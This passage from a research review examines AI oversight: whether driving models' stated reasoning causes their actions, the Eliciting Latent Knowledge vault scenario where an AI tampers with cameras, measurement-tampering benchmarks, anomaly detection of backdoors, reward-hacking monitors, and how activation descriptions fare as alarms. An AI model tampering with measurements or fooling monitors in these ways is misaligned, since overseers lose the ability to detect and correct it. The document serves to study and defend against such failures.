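They compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked whether, after a model wrote that it would go left or right, it planned a path that ended on that side. The table covers the three models they tested on the same set of real driving events.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
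|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% of blanking the cameras | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text is a good predictor of where the car will go, but deleting the text affects the path more than changing its meaning does. The text and the path may agree because they have a common cause, such as the driving instruction that the model receives. If so, an overseer could use the text to predict a turn but not to explain it. The researchers tested the fourth model, ORION, on other scenes, and it reacted no more to a reversed decision than to a paraphrase.

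The Alpamayo models respond more to changes in meaning, but the side they name predicts where the path ends no better than chance. The measurement may explain some of this. The examples from Alpamayo-1.5 are small moves, such as nudging right around a stopped truck, and if the road bends left, the path could still end on the left. Replacing a right nudge with a left one also can't move the path very far, so 19% may be a larger effect than it seems.

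In another test, the researchers edited the images to remove an object that the model had given as a reason for its action. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text did depend on the images. But the planned path didn't always change to match the new text. When the researchers removed a truck, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

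Developers are trying to train models whose words and actions agree. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), the DriveMA model states a short action before it plans a path and earns a reward when the two match, while other systems flag or reject mismatches as the car drives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward that combines the path's accuracy with a critic model's rating of how faithful the reasoning is. Rewarding agreement doesn't guarantee that the text causes the action, because a model could also earn the reward by choosing the path first and then describing it.

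### When the sensors mislead

In the cases so far, someone could check what the sensors reported. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case where that check fails. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out actions that should lead to such videos.

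Some of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predicted video would show nothing wrong, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation.

Developers could add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Activation oracles use much the same approach.

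Christiano and colleagues show that this training could produce either of two reporters. Given the video and actions $x$, the direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into an answer, $T(x)$. The human simulator instead gives the answer a person would reach from $x$, which is $H(x)$. People provide the training labels, so the labels are also $H(x)$ and the human simulator always matches them. The direct translator matches them only where $T(x) = H(x)$.

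| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Training: a trick fools the labeller | No | Yes | No, which training penalizes | Yes |
| In use: tampering that nobody could detect | No | None | No | Yes |

With perfect labels, the situation in the third row never arises, and training favours neither of the two. A few wrong labels make training favour the human simulator. Either way, the two disagree in the last row, where the overseer needs the answer and can't check it.

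### Why better labels don't settle it

Christiano and colleagues recommend using more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But they don't want to depend on this, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a way to fool every camera. They also consider three ways to improve the labels.

First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer didn't think to check. A reporter that imitates this observer will make mistakes in training, but one that imitates an extremely careful person who checks all 100 won't. The second reporter will still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

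Second, AI assistants could teach people that physics. This would help only if people could learn everything the predictor knows with reasonable effort. Training might give a network knowledge that would take far more computation to explain than to learn, much as a network might predict how a protein folds without anyone being able to say why.

Third, developers could search directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions. But that model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond", and then people couldn't use it to label whether the diamond is safe.

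The argument shows that the training could fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and accept that translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. *ELK prize results*, from a contest run by their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes a proposal to compare two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond and one without it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, this could also reward answers that differ for an irrelevant reason.

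Some experiments suggest that simple readers can generalize well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still extract the right answer from the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. But a single keyword triggered these errors, which may make the right answer easier to find than in a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

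Some verbalizers already behave a little like human simulators. For example, an oracle that relies on text inversion bases its answers on what a reader would have seen. The NLA reward doesn't depend on human answers, so the argument about labels doesn't apply to it directly. But the warm start still trains the verbalizer to imitate a reader, in this case Claude.

### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. The diamond is an object in a short Python program in which a robber and a protector take turns. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still in the vault: the highest shine among the contents, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The protector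 has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements, so all three are positive even though the diamond is gone.

A model first learned to predict the measurements. The detection methods then had to separate real positives from fake ones, using a trusted set of simple programs without tampering and an untrusted set labeled with the measurements but not with whether the diamond was there.

Tampering often fails partway, and one method makes use of this. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Researchers can train a probe to recognize such cases, then use it to look for the same signs where all three measurements are positive. This works only if failed and successful tampering look alike inside the model.

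Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion of results that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but they write in a summary table that all four did. Success also depended heavily on the task. In stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, some simple methods rated fake successes above real ones. No method made much progress on programs that passed their tests but were still wrong.

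The post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes tampering as probably the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem. The Alignment Research Center proposed a related approach, which is to check whether the model reached its prediction in the usual way, without asking it for the truth. If the model has an unusual reason for predicting that the diamond is safe, someone should investigate.

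This approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, has had uneven results. On the models with the "Bob" errors, it originally detected untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked across all its models and tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports much worse results for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B on tasks other than arithmetic. The detectors depended on the distance between activations for "Alice" prompts and "Bob" prompts, which was smaller in Llama.

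Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies from a model's loss, without using its activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If the model handles a new input in the usual way, its loss on that input should rise and fall with its loss on trusted examples. The method detected several kinds of backdoor in language models with an AUC of at least 0.98, even when the models' activations disguised the backdoor. They tested it mainly on backdoors, so it's unclear whether it would catch an AI that tampers with a camera. It also flags anomalies without describing what is wrong.

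For ordinary equipment, *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a faulty reading from a real change by whether other measurements are affected. A broken thermometer affects only its own reading, while a real rise in temperature also affects the pressure. The method treats anomalies as independent. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing, all three will fail together one time in a million, so a real event usually seems more likely. That reasoning doesn't hold if an AI has tampered with all three.

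Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) address the problem of labels in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and afterwards telling it that the evaluator is ideal. They tested this on one-digit sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user's wrong answer. On average, the model approved 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% after ordinary training, but three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour. A model could also respond to an "ideal evaluator" by simulating a very careful person, and would then miss whatever that person would miss.

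Descriptions of activations are another possible reporter. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* examines models used to detect reward hacking, where an AI exploits flaws in how its work is scored. On some datasets, descriptions of a monitor's activations revealed knowledge of the hacking better than the monitor's direct verdicts did. The monitor's chain of thought revealed more than the descriptions, but the two didn't always reveal the same cases, so an overseer might do best to read both.

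## How does reading descriptions affect human oversight?

Descriptions improve oversight only if people make better decisions after reading them. The most direct evidence comes from neonatal intensive care, where monitors record a baby's heart rate, blood oxygen, temperature and other vital signs every second. Researchers showed doctors and nurses the same readings either as graphs or as text, then compared the treatments they chose.

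### Text and graphs in intensive care

In a 2005 trial by Law and colleagues, 40 staff looked at scenarios from real patients and chose from a list of 18 possible actions, including doing nothing. Half of the scenarios were graphs and half were text summaries by two experts, who described the readings without interpreting them. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text, and took no longer. Most still said they preferred the graphs, so an overseer's preference may be a poor guide to which format works better.

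Some of the experts' summaries took several hours to write, which is impractical on a ward. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* presents BT-45, a prototype that generates such summaries automatically. The software detects spikes and trends, groups related events, selects the medically important ones, and describes them in sentences.

van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, compared graphs, human text and BT-45's text. At the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, 35 staff worked through 24 scenarios, eight in each format, with up to three minutes for each. Their score on a scenario was

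$$\frac{\text{appropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all appropriate actions}} - \frac{\text{inappropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all inappropriate actions}}$$

Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. Staff averaged 0.39 with human-written text, 0.34 with computer-generated text and 0.33 with graphs. The overall difference between formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060), but in separate comparisons human-written text did significantly better than each of the other two. Computer-generated text did about as well as graphs, which is encouraging because the staff were used to graphs and the summaries were new to them.

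The design may have favoured the human-written text, because the three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions were appropriate. A computer scientist checked their summaries for clinical interpretation, but the clinicians could still have emphasized the readings that supported those actions.

In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues looked at where the computer text fell short. The table gives average scores for six of the eight kinds of scenario, grouped by the main action the situation called for.

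| Main action | Human text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust breathing support (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 usually left out readings that it classified as sensor faults. That makes sense when a baby needs treatment, but in the first row staff had to fix the faulty sensor. In one BT-45 text, blood oxygen fell to 8.1 and then fell to 9.3. BT-45 had omitted a jump to 19 in between, which it had correctly identified as a sensor error, and readers complained that the sequence made no sense. BT-45 also described the chest and toe temperatures separately, while the experts compared them in one sentence. In the scenarios where staff should have done nothing, it gave a poor overview of the whole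 period, which probably made it harder to see that nothing needed attention.

That last problem matters for AI oversight because most transcripts are probably harmless. An NLA description covers one token and gives no overview, so an overseer who reads 50 of them has to work out whether they mean anything together.

Reiter and colleagues also found that BT-45 and the experts mostly chose different events to mention, and that texts with more events in common didn't get more similar scores. An expert's description is therefore not a reliable standard for judging a machine's. The machine's description should instead be judged by the decisions people make after reading it.

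The trial took place in a quiet room, and staff couldn't examine the babies. Hunter, Freer and colleagues ran a later system on the ward for two months, under supervision (*Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*). Neither van der Meulen and colleagues nor Law and colleagues planted false statements in the text, so their trials don't show how readers respond to incorrect descriptions.

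### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

Studies of AI advice do test this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

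The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve, even though the AI was usually right, because people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to increase reliance less than neutral ones, so the matter-of-fact text of most NLA descriptions could be enough to make people follow wrong predictions more often.

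*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the task. In the first experiment, 27 people answered visual pattern puzzles three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation in the form of text or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

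The researchers then gave each group a different kind of help, using an AI that was right on exactly 60% of the questions. They used the visual puzzles again, along with verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
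| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The differences on the visual puzzles weren't statistically significant. On the logic questions, language-model explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

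The difference may be because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question, step by step, and may notice a flaw. An overseer can check a claim about the transcript in a similar way. But nobody can check a description of an unspoken suspicion, such as "the model suspects a test", in this way, so it may be more like the explanations that only raised confidence.

Showing overseers the evidence for each claim could help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found people rejected more of a language model's wrong answers when it cited sources. But explanations and sources also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An interface could show the relevant transcript passage next to each claim. This would expose invented quotations, but it could also make an unsupported claim about the model's motives seem more credible.

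Past success can also affect how people treat the next claim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made language-model advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. Advisers were also more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and this difference was clearest for human advisers. If overseers react the same way, they might more easily believe a verbalizer that once helped them find faulty training data, even when its later descriptions are wrong.

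No published trial seems to have tested whether people make better decisions about an AI model after reading descriptions of its activations. In the closest studies, people judged labels for neurons in image models or the images used to score them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how well explanations fitted 60 neurons. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers marked the images that contained a given concept, and the researchers used these marks to score 1,000 explanations for $720. These studies measure whether a label is accurate, not whether it helps anyone decide if a model is safe. Denamganaï's experiment on telling true descriptions from false ones used software instead of a human overseer because it required more comparisons than people could make.

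Researchers could adapt the design of the intensive care trials by giving two groups of auditors the same set of models, some harmless and some with known hidden traits, and providing descriptions to only one group. They could then compare the groups' decisions. A third group could read descriptions of unrelated activations. If that group became as confident as the group with the real descriptions, confidence would be a poor sign that the descriptions had helped.

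### How small error rates add up

A verbalizer that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. If it makes one independent error per 1,000 descriptions, as in the example about test awareness, software that checks 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 4.9% of harmless transcripts. These numbers are invented.

Now suppose that one transcript in 1,000 really is bad, and that the software flags 80% of the bad transcripts and 4% of the harmless ones. If $p$ is the proportion of transcripts that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the proportion of flagged transcripts that are bad is

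$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.04} \approx 0.02$$

Only about 2% of the flags are real, because harmless transcripts are so much more common. An independent second check that detects 80% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of harmless ones would improve this a lot. For 100,000 transcripts, the numbers are:

| | Bad | Harmless | Proportion that are bad |
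|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged from the descriptions | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 64 | 200 | 24% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review a transcript, the second check cuts review time from about 680 hours to 44. But it also makes the system miss 36 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 20.

This improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. The second check flags 5% of all harmless transcripts, which is 4,995. If its errors are independent of the first check's, the two will share only about 200 false alarms. But the 4,995 could also include all 3,996 of the first check's false alarms. If the second check also caught the same 80 bad transcripts, it would rule out none of the first check's flags, and still only 2% of them would be real. Developers would have to test the second check on transcripts that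 the first has already flagged to find out how much it adds.

Two checks that rely on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. A second description from the same verbalizer will reflect the same habits, such as mentioning "book" for every model in a test. Different verbalizers may also share mistakes, because both may have started as copies of the target model or been trained to write on texts by the same version of Claude. If one grader reads both sets of descriptions, it may misinterpret the same ambiguous phrase twice. A search of the training data or an intervention on the model is a better second check, because it would usually fail for different reasons.

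Agreement within one transcript has the same weakness. If the software required two suspicious descriptions instead of one, it would flag only about 0.12% of harmless transcripts, provided the errors were independent. But a misleading phrase could affect the activations at many tokens. If errors came in groups of ten, this rule would hardly reduce false alarms, and the reviewer would see ten descriptions supporting the same wrong conclusion. The rule would also discard any real warning sign that appeared in only one description.

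### When another model summarizes the descriptions

With 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 transcripts, and about 500 tokens per description, an overseer would have about 25 million tokens to read. In practice, a model will summarize the descriptions, which can lose information a second time.

Suppose 30 of those 50,000 descriptions, all from one transcript, mention a plan to delete logs. A summary of the main themes would probably leave the plan out, because it appears in only 0.06% of the descriptions. Including every rare claim would add thousands of confabulations to the summary. The summarizing model can't reliably tell which rare claims are true, because it doesn't see the activations either.

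Summaries can also add errors. They could turn "This may be a test" into "the model suspected a test", or a few scattered remarks into a story about a plan. The intensive care results suggest that readers benefit from a coherent account, but if the descriptions don't include how the monitored model got from one state to the next, any such account comes from the summarizing model. The summarizing model might also discard garbled or contradictory descriptions as noise, much as BT-45 discarded sensor errors, and the overseer would then miss signs that the verbalizer wasn't working.

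There seems to be no study of how well models summarize descriptions of activations. The closest evidence comes from *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which collected plausibility ratings for answers to common-sense questions, 3,000 from people and 13,600 from language models. Arguments written by a language model for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, and the models were more sensitive to them than people were. Summarizing descriptions is a different task, but this result is a reason to doubt that a model would resist a fluent false claim better than a person would.

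Developers can at least measure this second loss by comparing a summary with the descriptions it came from. They could insert descriptions of a known problem and count how often summaries mention it. Summaries could also link each claim to the original descriptions and show the number that support it, and overseers could read a random sample of descriptions in full.

### Hypotheses, alarms and assurances

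How reliable a description needs to be depends on what the overseer uses it for. A researcher trying to explain odd behaviour can tolerate a lot of errors if hypotheses are easy to test. If one in ten hypotheses is right and each takes an hour to test, finding a right one takes ten hours on average.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about Anthropic's NLAs, recommends that auditors start with behaviour they can't explain, generate descriptions at the relevant tokens, look for repeated themes, and test the strongest one by an independent method. The post also suggests that more people could take part in audits, because reading a paragraph takes less expertise than reading an attribution graph. That seems right for coming up with hypotheses, though testing them will often still require a specialist. A convincing description could also make researchers confident enough to skip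 the test. Deciding beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis would help prevent this.

Using descriptions as an alarm requires much more. Developers need to know the detection and false-alarm rates on realistic transcripts, and they need enough people to review the flags. They also need a rule that works for every transcript. Denamganaï points out that his comparisons don't test this, because they rank descriptions separately within each conversation. This in effect lets the overseer use a different threshold for each conversation, while a deployed alarm usually has one threshold for all of them. A method could therefore rank descriptions well within each conversation and still work badly as an alarm.

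The error rates may also change as the target model changes. Dingeto found that the performance of linear probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the activations still contained the information the probes used. Adjusting for the change in the model's internal format restored it. NLAs may be less fragile, since they often still work on lightly fine-tuned models, but developers who monitor a model during training would need to keep rechecking them.

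The most demanding use is to certify that nothing is wrong. With the invented rates above, 20 of the 100 bad transcripts raise no flag, and neither do 95,904 of the harmless ones. The chance that an unflagged transcript is bad is therefore

$$\frac{20}{20 + 95{,}904} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}$$

compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. That is a real improvement, but it depends on the 80% detection rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 1,200, hardly better than before. For real activations, nobody knows the detection rate.

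A description can also omit a problem because the verbalizer was applied to the wrong layer or token, or because mentioning the problem wouldn't have improved the reconstruction. If the verbalizer systematically misses a motive, reading more clean transcripts adds little evidence that the motive is absent.

A description of the model as acting in good faith may be no better than silence about its intentions, because a fooled observer would write the same thing. For example, an observer who relies on a camera would report that a diamond is safe even if a thief had taken it and tampered with the camera so that it still showed the diamond.

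### Keeping descriptions out of training rewards

If descriptions reveal a problem, developers may be tempted to reward the model for benign descriptions. This can make the descriptions uninformative, because they may improve even if the model's behaviour does not.

The case for keeping descriptions out of training rewards starts from the fact that a description is useful as evidence only if its likelihood depends on whether the model is behaving well. Denamganaï gives the example of "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation and so provides no information about any of them. A reassuring description that appeared regardless of what the model was doing would be just as useless, although it would sound much more informative.

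Developers might not notice the loss, because fewer alarms would look like success whether the training had fixed the problem or only changed the descriptions. To tell the difference, they would need another way to find out what the model was representing, and they use descriptions largely because they lack one.

Standard NLA training avoids this problem because the target model is frozen, so its activations can't adapt to the verbalizer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* predicts that within a year someone will publish work that uses descriptions as a training reward, and advises companies that buy AI models to ask developers whether they have done this.

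Dingeto trained target models to make their activations more like an NLA's reconstructions of them. This training removed information that probes had previously found, and newly trained probes couldn't recover it. The models' ability to predict text didn't change, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss. The experiment is only indirect evidence for caution about rewarding benign descriptions, but it shows that training a model to suit its verbalizer can destroy information that an overseer might need.

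Developers shouldn't ignore a problem once they have found it, but they can fix its cause without rewarding the model for clean descriptions. When descriptions suggested that Claude had learned to guess users' native languages, researchers could look for faulty training data and correct it. Developers could then use descriptions to check whether the repair had worked. But if they kept retraining until the descriptions looked clean, they would be selecting for clean descriptions, which carries some of the same risk as rewarding them. They could reduce this risk by setting aside one verbalizer for a final check and not using its results to choose between versions of the model.

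The argument doesn't rule out every kind of training that makes a model easier to read. Dingeto's RECAP method uses the facts as its standard, whereas a reward for benign descriptions would favour good news whether or not it was true.
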